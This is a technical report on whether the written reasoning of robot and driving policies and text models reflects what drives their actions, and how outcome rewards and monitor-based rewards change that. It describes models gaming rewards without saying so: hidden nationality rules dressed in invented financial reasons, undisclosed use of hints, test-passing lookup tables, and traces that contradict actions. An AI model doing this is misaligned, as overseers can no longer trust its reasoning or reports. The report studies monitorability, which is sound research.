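# How reinforcement fine-tuning and monitoring pressure affect the faithfulness of embodied reasoning

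## Robots that reason in text and the training that shapes them

Vision-language-action policies (VLAs) are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output the movements of a robot or a vehicle. In the past few years, researchers have trained some of them to write a few sentences about the scene and the plan before they output a movement. This text can improve the movements. It can also help people understand them, but only if it reflects how the network chose them.

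A driving model's written reasoning can contradict the path it outputs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on 66 real driving scenes from Germany, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to paint one hazard into each. In a scene with an added cyclist, a planner whose training had rewarded only the accuracy of its path wrote that the car should slow down, but output a path in which the car sped up. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving VLA from NVIDIA, wrote that it would yield, then steered without braking. Another planner, whose reward also covered agreement between text and path, wrote about the cyclist and braked.

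This is a single artificial scene. None of the models had trained on generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the test as a directional signal about reasoning, not a measure of driving skill. The test was also open-loop, meaning each planner output a six-second path that no car drove, so nobody knows whether the planner would have corrected itself half a second later. Still, a safety operator reading only the text would have expected the car to slow.

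### Policies, planners and written reasoning

A plain vision-language-action model (VLA) generates actions directly from an image and an instruction. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a reasoning VLA, which first writes a plan and then generates actions conditioned on it. When told to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket, the paper's policy writes the whole plan, the steps already completed, and the current step. It then moves the arm for a while before writing again. The text a model writes before its answer or action is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

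An embodied reasoner is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) that reasons in text about a physical scene. It can be part of a vision-language-action model (VLA), or it can plan and leave the movement to another system. *RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its model as a high-level "brain" for perception, reasoning and planning that other systems can use for control. One released variant writes manipulation plans with object locations in the text, and another outputs low-level actions directly. If a planner passes a written plan to a separate controller, a reader can see everything that was passed on, whereas movement produced within a single network can also depend on internal computation that never appears in the text.

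The name "embodied chain-of-thought reasoning" comes from Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a conference paper that first circulated in 2024. Prompting a language model to think step by step often helps it, but they argue that this works much less well on a standard VLA because the VLA's training examples are relatively simple. A robot also has to know where things are, so a plan purely in words is not enough. They therefore trained the policy to write out the task, a plan, the current sub-task, the next movement, the position of the gripper and boxes around the labelled objects in view, in that fixed order, before it outputs an action.

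Zawalski and colleagues built the policy on OpenVLA, then the strongest open-source VLA, and generated the reasoning text automatically from existing robot demonstrations. Success on tasks that required generalisation rose by 28 percentage points over OpenVLA with no additional robot data. The project page reports more than 300 real-world trials per policy, over 14 tasks with new objects, instructions and spatial relations. People can also correct the robot by typing a hint, which a language model converts into the usual reasoning format. The policy then chooses its actions based on the edited reasoning. With such corrections, it solved tasks it had previously failed. This is decent evidence that text can steer the arm, but it does not establish that the text the policy writes for itself is always what steers it.

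Driving systems use a similar layout. Foutter and colleagues' planners first write a description of the scene and a short justification for the intended manoeuvre. They then pick two labels from a closed list, one for speed (such as "yield") and one for steering (such as "lane keeping"). Finally, they output a six-second path as 24 waypoints, a quarter of a second apart.

### Learning from demonstrations

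Training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, text and movement together. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier model in the Alpamayo family, gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid o)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the observation (camera images and the car's recent motion), $z$ is the reasoning trace in the dataset, and $a$ is the path the expert drove. $\pi_\theta(z, a \mid o)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that trace and path together, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Training lowers the loss by making the demonstrated text and path more probable. The model at the end of this stage is called the supervised checkpoint.

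Human drivers leave no written reasons for their decisions, so researchers have to add them. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to do this. They gave it the camera image with the car's subsequent path drawn over it, a bird's-eye plot of the same path and a chart of the car's speed, and instructed it to write a justification without mentioning the drawn path or the charts. NVIDIA's team combined human labels with automatic ones from models such as GPT-5. Their labelling models looked for causes only in the two seconds before the decision, but used the following six seconds to identify the decision.

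In both cases the text is an explanation someone wrote afterwards, knowing what the driver did. It may well be a good explanation, but the supervised checkpoint learns from it that this kind of text goes with this kind of path, and a model can learn that without learning to use the text to choose the path.

### Learning from rewards

NVIDIA's team points out that imitation is only a proxy for what engineers want. A model that imitates well can still drive badly. Reinforcement fine-tuning therefore starts with the supervised checkpoint and samples several outputs from it for the same scene. A reward function scores each output, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

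An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, the trajectory or the success of the task, and ignores the trace. In mathematics it can be as simple as whether the answer is right. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-R1 learned long chains of reasoning from rewards of this kind, without a separate model to grade the steps. In driving, the usual measure of outcome is trajectory error, or average displacement error (ADE):

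$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t - a_t^{*}\rVert$$

$T$ is the number of waypoints, $a_t$ is the waypoint the model predicts for step $t$, and $a_t^{*}$ is the expert's position at that step. The reward is minus the ADE, so a path closer to the expert's gets a higher reward. This was the only reward used to train the planner that wrote about slowing for the cyclist.

To turn scores into updates, Foutter and colleagues and NVIDIA's team both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each output with the others for the same input:

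$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

$G$ is the number of outputs in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and the sum over $j$ divided by $G$ is the group's average reward. The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of output $i$. Many implementations also divide it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts scenes with large and small reward differences on the same scale. *SmartThinker* (2026), a paper on shortening language models' reasoning, gives a simplified account in which a positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative advantage makes it less likely.

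Suppose a planner samples four outputs for one scene, and their paths miss the expert's by an average of 2, 3, 4 and 7 metres. The rewards are −2, −3, −4 and −7, and subtracting their average of −4 from each gives advantages of +2, +1, 0 and −3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets out an objective that applies an output's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that output. So if the output with the 2-metre error included a sentence about a pedestrian who was not there, the update favours that sentence along with the path.

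The same objective limits changes to the model in two ways. It clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each token, which leaves little incentive to change that probability much in a single update. It also subtracts a penalty, with weight $\beta$, when the model drifts from a reference model, typically the supervised checkpoint. Foutter and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per scene and set $\beta$ to zero for all their planners, so their objective had no term to keep the text close to the wording of the demonstrations.

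### Monitors, and monitors inside the reward

A monitor is a person or model that reads the reasoning trace to judge what the system is doing. NVIDIA's team lists runtime safety checks and monitoring among the advantages of having a car reason in text. For example, a monitor could alert a remote operator whenever the trace mentions a pedestrian but the planned path does not slow the car. As long as the monitor's judgments are not used in training, training does not reward the model for writing text that passes the monitor.

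Monitoring pressure is training in which the verdict does enter the reward. A simple version is

$$r = -\mathrm{ADE} + \lambda\, m(o, z, a)$$

where $m$ is the monitor's score for the trace $z$, in light of the scene $o$ and the path $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. With $\lambda$ at zero this is the plain outcome reward again.

In the driving study, a general-purpose vision-language model scored each of one planner's outputs from 0 to 5 for how well its reasoning matched a reference. The reward for the other planner, the one that braked for the cyclist, gave equal weight to trajectory error, correct formatting, and the score from Pinocchio, a critic the team had trained to check whether image, text and path agree. A model that scores this kind of agreement is called a consistency critic.

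Both planners were trained under monitoring pressure in the broad sense, since a judge of the reasoning trace contributed to the reward. But neither judge checked for a particular kind of misconduct. If a monitor penalised any trace that mentioned rolling through a stop sign, training could raise the monitor's score by changing the driving or by changing only the text.

### Useful, consistent and faithful reasoning

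People who praise a robot's reasoning may have any of three properties in mind.

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance. For example, when a fallen tree blocks the lane, a planner that first writes that the next lane is clear and the centre line dashed may change lanes successfully more often than a planner that writes nothing. *Alpamayo-R1* has planning accuracy up to 12% better in difficult cases than a baseline that outputs only a trajectory. This gain doesn't show why planning improved. Training on explanations might just teach the network to recognise trees and lane markings better, which would improve the driving even if the text played no part in choosing the path.

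Reasoning is consistent when it agrees with the action. For example, the trace describes a red light and the need to stop, and the waypoints stop at the line. Consistency can also mean agreement between the trace and the scene, or between one step of the trace and the next. A large part of its appeal is that anyone with the image, the text and the path can check it without examining the network's internals. But a consistent trace can still give the wrong reason for an action. The network might have computed the stop from the brake lights of the car in front, without using the sentence about the red light.

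Faithful reasoning reflects the process that produced the action, and testing for it requires an intervention. When a planner says it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, Foutter and colleagues suggest removing the tree from the image. If the tree really was the reason, the planner should now drive straight on. This is a good test of the stated reason but a weaker test of whether the text affects the action, because a planner that works out its path from the image alone and separately writes sensible text would also pass. Their other example tests the text more directly. It keeps the image the same, replaces "lane keeping" in the trace with "turn right", and checks whether the path turns right. If the car stays in its lane, those words did not determine its path.

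A mismatch between text and movement is hard to interpret because a robot may use its plan but execute it badly. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the written plans were fully accurate on familiar tasks, and most failures came from the part of the policy that generates actions. A robot that writes "soup" and picks up the cream cheese may have failed in this way. The planner in the cyclist scene could have had a similar problem, but nobody tested this by editing its text.

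Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between text and action. Wu and colleagues define embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness as the expectation that the actions will bring about what the text describes. To improve it, they sample several action sequences, simulate the results, and have a vision-language model pick the sequence that best fits the plan. The plan then influences what the robot does through an outside selector, but the way the policy generates actions doesn't change. Foutter and colleagues state that their agreement score is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness in the causal sense, yet they also report their gains as gains in faithfulness. From here on, this report calls agreement between text and action "consistency" and uses "faithfulness" only to mean that the trace reflects the process behind the action, whichever word a given paper uses.

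In text models, outcome rewards have made written reasoning more revealing only up to a point, and rewards for text that looks good to a monitor have made misbehaviour harder to detect in that reasoning. Unlike a text model's reasoning, a robot's trace comes before a movement that people can observe and compare with the text. That leaves two questions about embodied models: how outcome rewards affect their traces, and how those traces change when the reward also depends on a judge's assessment of the text.

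## What outcome rewards do to reasoning in text models

Faithfulness is easier to study in text models than in robots. A researcher can add a sentence to a question, see whether the answer changes, and read the reasoning trace to see whether the model mentions the added sentence.

### The hint test

The hint test measures how often a reasoning trace acknowledges that a hint changed the model's answer. For example, the test might add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C. If the model switches from C to A, the added sentence probably caused the switch. Other versions put the hinted answer in the question's metadata or in a snippet of grading code, or mark one of the options with a black square.

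Comparing answers with and without the hint misses some cases, because the model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore ask each question twice, each time with a hint pointing to a different wrong answer, and count the model as influenced only if its answer follows the hint both times. Another model then judges whether the trace gives the hint as a reason for the answer, rather than just mentioning it in passing.

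*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one of its examples, a hinted model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear. The trace never mentions the hint, but the model may well have used that strained reading to reach its answer. This is a fair objection to treating the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness, but a monitor reading the trace would still see a bad argument without knowing what led to it.

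Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, report that in work from 2025, outcome-based training raised disclosure early on, but disclosure often levelled off or fell with longer training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can make models use hints more without proportionally increasing how often they disclose that use.

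Anthropic reports in its documentation for some recent Claude models that these models rarely use such hints, which would leave the test with little to measure. In a 2026 replication, all thirty models tested, including ten Claude models, still followed wrong hints some of the time, though the newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The test therefore still works, but its results are harder to interpret because many newer models show only a summary of their reasoning, and two judge models gave quite different disclosure rates for the same DeepSeek-R1 traces. All thirty models also disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, so tests that use only wrong hints probably overestimate how often models disclose hints.

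### Training a model on a known shortcut

It is reasonable to expect a model trained with outcome rewards to state in its reasoning the rule that earns the reward, because writing the rule out should help the model apply it and the reward doesn't penalise doing so. *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a very simple rule.

One experiment used GRPO to train a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to analyse a loan application in writing and then approve or reject it. The reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, but typically in a recap of the application, and they had appeared almost as often before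 training.

The model wrote financial arguments that fitted the decision. Arditi and colleagues show two applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality, both with expenses $1,090 above income. The model called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian but wrote that the risk of default was relatively high for the American.

They then took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application while keeping each trace the same, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so most of them did depend on the text of the trace. A trace can therefore have a large causal effect on a decision and still be misleading. Here, nationality affected the decision by shaping the argument, but someone reading a single trace could not have spotted the rule.

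Arditi and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They used a single model, and its earlier training as a chat assistant may have discouraged it from citing nationality. They also tried rules based on other attributes, such as occupation and income. Disclosure tended to rise during training if citing the attribute had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and to fall if it had correlated with wrong ones. This makes sense, because reinforcement fine-tuning can only favour sentences the model already writes some of the time.

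One could therefore try to train the model to write such sentences before reinforcement fine-tuning. Turpin and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and called it verbalization fine-tuning. They collected questions on which the model had changed its answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint. Claude 4 Sonnet edited the model's reasoning to acknowledge the hint, and the team trained the model on the edited text, using two kinds of hint. They then ran GRPO with a deliberately flawed reward function that rewarded the wrong answer the hint pointed to on 90% of the questions.

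With or without this preparation, the models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but they differed in how often they disclosed it. On five kinds of hint that verbalization fine-tuning had not covered, the original model acknowledged the hint in 8% of the cases where it mattered. This rose to 43% after verbalization fine-tuning, and to 94% after verbalization fine-tuning and then GRPO. After both steps, 6% of responses were undetected reward hacks, meaning hinted answers with no acknowledgement. The share was 88% when the team ran GRPO on the original model, and 99% when it first trained the model to ignore hints.

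Turpin and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its hacks, so the reward did not include the judge's verdict. The rise from 43% to 94% therefore came from an outcome reward strengthening a habit the model already had.

The 94% somewhat overstates how faithful the model became. By the end of training, the model acknowledged a hint almost every time, and because every hint now changed its answer, no acknowledgement could be wrong. At earlier checkpoints, the team could measure both missed and false acknowledgements. Balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance, peaked at 77% and later fell to 57%. The acknowledgements also became less informative, and many noted only that a hint pointed to some answer. The five new kinds of hint were also fairly similar to the two used in training.

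### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A hint test covers one cause, chosen by the researcher, and gives little evidence about whether the rest of the trace contributes to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores that don't require a hint.

The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), involves cutting the trace short. Suppose the trace has $T$ tokens. The researchers keep only the first $k$ of them, force the model to answer at once, and record $p_k$, the probability it now assigns to the answer it gave after the full trace. They repeat this for every $k$ and compute

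$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p_T)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, and $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the probability of the final answer is 0.9 throughout the trace, CIR is 0, and the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote anything. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms).

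The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether another reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give what remains to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace can skip steps and still pass, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

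Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles, and trained Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 examples of each with GRPO and a pure outcome reward. They picked tasks on which the model did neither perfectly nor very badly before this training. The model could already follow instructions but had not been trained to write long reasoning before an answer.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. On matrix-manipulation puzzles, for example, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, was writing the trace "reasoning process here", the placeholder text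 from its instructions.

The pattern varied with the model and the task. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks, whereas SR generally improved for the 7-billion one. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 50-point line is therefore best read as describing these 40 puzzles with this model, not as a general threshold.

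Yu and colleagues think this happens because the model can learn many of these tasks without using the trace. To check this, they repeated the training but told the model to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as training with reasoning, with an average difference of roughly five points. On tasks where either score was high, training with reasoning led by 18 points. This fits how GRPO works, because if good and bad traces lead to the same answer, the reward does not consistently favour the good ones.

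One of two remedies was to fine-tune the model on a few worked traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before GRPO. This fine-tuning covered eight tasks with scores near zero and used only the reasoning, without the final answers. Without this step, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during GRPO. With 64 traces, CIR rose to about 0.4, SR reached about 0.65, and accuracy also ended higher. Even two or eight traces helped somewhat.

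The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. Raising one score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its trace, but a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question also improved. Rewarding SR is also a mild form of monitoring pressure.

### Training runs that made traces easier to monitor

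Xiong and colleagues found larger benefits from outcome rewards, at least with some kinds of training data. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps, rewarding correct answers and, with a small weight, correct formatting. The training problems came from mathematics, code, science or instruction following (tasks with constraints that a program can check), or from mixtures of these.

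Along the way they ran hint tests and scored "monitorability", how well a monitor could tell from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. Roughly, the score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced ones that it clears, so a model that mentions hints indiscriminately scores low. The table shows the average change in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, across the two models and several test sets.

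| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early. Xiong and colleagues calculated the early figure from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, which inflates it somewhat because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Still, the gains clearly depended on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science made its traces harder to monitor on code questions. Adding a stage of instruction-following problems after other training raised the peak score of both models. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor.

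Xiong and colleagues also looked at the models' attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the output draws on earlier text. Monitorability was higher when the trace or the answer attended more to the prompt, and lower when the answer attended more to the trace. Attention is only a rough guide to causation, but they warn that the hint score could give "a false sense of monitorability". A model might describe the hint accurately in its trace while taking its answer directly from the prompt.

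### Reconciling the two results

This warning suggests one way to reconcile Xiong and colleagues with Yu and colleagues. The hint score measures whether a model reports a cause of its answer in the trace, while CIR measures whether the answer depends on the trace. Both could be right if training made models report hints more often but rely on their traces less. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues also replaced the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with better hint scores generally did better on this test too, though the relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

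The starting models seem to matter more. Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already trained on long written reasoning, while Yu and colleagues' models had not. When Yu and colleagues added a small amount of this training first, GRPO raised CIR instead of lowering it. This is the best evidence available on the disagreement, because they changed the starting point and kept the tasks the same. The verbalization fine-tuning results are also consistent with this explanation, since the same flawed reward produced very different traces depending on what the model had learned beforehand.

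In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. As training went on, the responses that followed a hint disclosed it less and less often. This model, too, started without training in long reasoning. Mathematics was also the only kind of data with which Xiong and colleagues' models got worse after step 300, so the type of problem may explain part of the decline.

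None of this is settled, because neither Xiong and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues computed both the hint score and CIR on the same checkpoints, and all the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### What an embodied result would have to show

An equivalent result for a robot or a driving model would be a curve over training steps under a pure outcome reward, starting from the supervised checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could wrongly suggest that more training helps, because a model whose traces improve for 300 steps and then get worse can still finish with a modest net gain.

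Each point on the curve would need several measurements. Jia and colleagues' code-repair experiment is a good template. The reward depended only on tests the model could see. The model's pass rate on those tests approached 100%, but its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32% because it was increasingly writing lookup tables of the expected outputs. Its reasoning traces almost never mentioned this. Anyone who saw only the task score would have thought the run was a success, and the disclosure rate alone would not have shown whether there was anything to disclose.

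For an embodied model, the corresponding measurements are how well it drives or completes the task, how often a planted cue changes its movement, and how often the trace mentions the cue in those cases. A disclosure rate means little without knowing how often cues change the movement, because that frequency can change a lot during training. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, hints of the kinds held out from verbalization fine-tuning influenced about 10% of the original model's answers before GRPO and nearly all of them afterwards. The curve would also have to show how much the movement changes when someone cuts or edits the trace.

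It would help to train a second copy of the policy with the same reward but no reasoning trace. If that copy drives just as well, the outcome reward probably did little to make the first one use what it writes.

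## How the reward reaches the reasoning and the action

In the text models described so far, one network wrote the reasoning and then the answer, so any update could change both. In a robot policy, the reasoning text may come from one network and the movement from another, and what passes between them may be a sentence, a list of numbers or nothing. The same outcome reward can therefore change the reasoning text in one policy and barely affect it in another.

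### One model for text and movement

The simplest design is a single network that writes the trace and then outputs action tokens, each encoding a small part of the movement. Training on an outcome reward updates the parameters that produce both the trace and the action tokens. The camera images stay in the network's context, so the movement can depend on the trace, the images, or both. A monitor can read the whole trace but can't tell from it how much the trace influenced the movement.

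Suppose a driving model of this kind samples four outputs, or rollouts, for a scene with a cyclist near the lane. The expert driver held a steady speed because the cyclist was turning off. The reward is the negative of the trajectory error, and this version of GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Rollout | Trajectory error | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
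|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | −2 | +2 | +1.26 |
| B | 3 m | −3 | +1 | +0.63 |
| C | 5 m | −5 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | 6 m | −6 | −2 | −1.26 |

The average reward is −4 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(4+1+1+4)/4} \approx 1.58$, so rollout A's advantage is 2/1.58, or about 1.26.

Now let the trace in rollout A claim that the cyclist is moving into the lane and that the car will slow down, while its path holds a steady speed. The trace in rollout B correctly describes the cyclist turning off, and its path also holds a steady speed but runs a little wide. Leaving out clipping and the adjustment for length, rollout $i$ pushes the parameters in the direction

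$$A_i\left[\sum_{t \in \text{text}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}) + \sum_{t \in \text{path}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})\right]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$ is the change in parameters that makes token $t$ more probable, given everything before it. The same $A_i$ multiplies both sums. The false words about slowing down get a weight of +1.26, exactly as much as the waypoints they contradict. The accurate sentence in rollout B gets +0.63, half as much, because its path was a metre worse.

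Tokens with equal weight can still change in probability by different amounts, since a word the model was already almost certain to write can hardly become more likely. But the text's weight isn't reduced when the text is wrong. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on an embodied reasoner, also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Its training runs divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, which would change the numbers in the table but would still give text and path the same weight.

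Over many rollouts, accidents like this can cancel out. Suppose the path does not depend on the trace at all. The advantage depends only on the paths, so it is unrelated to the wording, and the average push on a trace $z_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid o)\right] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid o)\right] = 0$$

because the advantages in each group add up to zero. The false sentence about the cyclist will turn up with bad paths as often as with good ones. The reward then gives the text no consistent direction, though chance can still make the wording drift over a finite training run.

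If the path depends on the trace, sentences that lead to better paths get higher advantages on average, so training favours them. This makes the text more useful, but not necessarily more accurate. A model that drives too fast near junctions might do better after writing that a car ahead is braking, whether or not there is one.

This argument covers only the reward's direct effect on the text. Text and movement share parameters, so an update that improves the path can also change the wording.

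Engineers could give the text and the action separate credit, but few do. According to *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), methods for training language-model agents mostly don't distinguish reasoning tokens from action tokens, even when they assign different credit to different steps of a task. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) similarly reports that many methods for vision-language models still give every generated token the same training signal.

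#### Evidence that the reward can make the trace matter

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied an outcome reward to a robot policy of this design. The 2.9-billion-parameter model writes a trace one token at a time, then produces a short sequence of arm movements all at once, based on the image, the instruction and the trace. The model was rewarded for completing the task in simulation, with a small bonus for correct formatting, but not for the content of the trace. An episode includes many rounds of writing and moving that all share one advantage, so a sentence written at the start gets credit for success at the end.

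The team then changed how the simulated arm carried out its movements, by limiting its joints. The table shows how far success fell.

| Policy | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No reasoning (π0-FAST, the policy they started from) | 31.6 |
| Supervised checkpoint, with trace | 32.0 |
| After reinforcement fine-tuning, with trace | 24.4 |
| After reinforcement fine-tuning, trace masked | 27.7 |

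Yin and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward turned the text into a working part of the policy. Reinforcement fine-tuning reduced the fall by 7.6 points, and masking the trace removed 3.3 points of that gain, so a little under half of the added robustness needed the trace at run time. Some of those 3.3 points may also reflect the disruption of hiding text from a policy that had always had it. Their other conclusion, that the supervised checkpoint's text played no part in adapting to the change, has weaker support and goes too far, because a policy could rely on its text and still cope badly with a stiff arm.

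The effect depended on the kind of change. When the team altered camera angles, lighting or the wording of instructions, the scores before and after reinforcement fine-tuning differed by at most 0.1 points. The team ran all of this fine-tuning in simulation because trial and error on a physical arm would have been unsafe.

In another comparison, a version of the policy trained without reasoning at any stage reached 93.8% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, while the version with reasoning reached 97.0%. Both had the same reinforcement fine-tuning, but they learned from different data. The difference could therefore come from what the network learned while training on the reasoning text, rather than from the text the robot writes before it moves.

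### Reasoning that helps during training

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, set out to separate these explanations. They considered three reasons why reasoning might help a robot policy:

- Learning to write the reasoning improves the network's internal representations, for example by making it attend to where the relevant object is.
- The reasoning acts as a curriculum. The network first learns the easy step from a described movement to an action, and then works up to going straight from image to action.
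- The extra tokens give the network more computation before it acts, whatever they contain.

If a given reason is correct, one part of the usual recipe should be enough by itself, and that part is different for each reason. The team trained policies with only some of the parts, using MiniVLA, a one-billion-parameter model, and tested them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks.

| Recipe | Writes reasoning at run time? | Result on LIBERO-90 |
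|---|---|---|
| Full embodied chain of thought | Yes | 90.8% success |
| Reasoning dropout: text precedes the action in training, but is missing from some examples | No | 89.4% success |
| Pre-training: learn to write reasoning, then learn to act | No | 5.4% above a standard VLA |
| Scaffolding: text is in the context, but the network doesn't learn to write it | No | 2.9% above |
| Co-training: half of each batch is reasoning only, half actions only | No | 1.9% above |
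| Thinking tokens: empty tokens in place of text | Empty tokens only | 3.8% below, on average |

The empty tokens made the policy worse, which is evidence against computation alone explaining the benefit, at least for a model this small. Scaffolding weakly supports the curriculum idea. Reasoning dropout did clearly better than scaffolding, and the only difference is that scaffolding doesn't train the network to produce the text. Learning to write the reasoning therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

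Co-training barely helped, even though it also teaches the network to write reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learned to act and to reason with largely separate parameters, so its actions never came to rely on the better representations. They did not examine the network's internals to check this.

The dropout policy can also write out its reasoning at run time, so the same trained network can be tested with and without the text. Writing it out did not improve performance on LIBERO-90, but it did on a real robot arm with the more varied tasks of the BridgeData V2 dataset. There, the policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle without the text. Full chain-of-thought reasoning was also still the best method on the real arm, although pre-training and dropout both beat standard VLAs and ran about three times as fast as full reasoning. The team suggests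 that LIBERO's reasoning is repetitive enough for the network to absorb during training, whereas the real tasks vary too much for that.

A trace can therefore improve a policy through training without driving its actions at run time. This weakens the common argument that a robot's reasoning can be trusted because the policy performs better with it, and so must be using it. Reinforcement fine-tuning might help in the same way, because training on the text tokens also changes parameters that the policy uses to choose actions. Chen and colleagues studied only supervised training, so this remains a conjecture.

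### A reasoner with a separate action module

Many recent policies use a vision-language model to write the reasoning and a smaller network, called an action expert, to produce the movement. The action expert typically starts with random noise and refines it over several steps into a path. It uses the vision-language model's internal representation of the images, the instruction and, usually, the reasoning.

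An outcome reward could update the reasoner, the action expert, or both. GRPO needs the probability of each output. A text model provides this token by token, but an action expert that refines noise into a path doesn't provide it as directly, so the reasoner is easier to train this way. When a paper reports "reinforcement learning" on such a policy, the training may have left the action expert unchanged.

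Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, tested whether the action expert needs the written reasoning. They trained three policies with the same architecture and robot data. One learned no reasoning. Another learned to write reasoning, and its action expert could attend to the text. The third, TacitVLA, learned the same reasoning, but a mask hid the text from its action expert. All training was supervised, with no reward.

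| Measure | No reasoning | Reasoning hidden from the action expert | Reasoning visible to the action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on LIBERO-Plus (altered scenes and instructions) | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Score in closed-loop driving simulation | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| At-fault collisions in the same simulation | 6.9% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Delay before each action, LIBERO | 147 ms | 147 ms | 495 ms |
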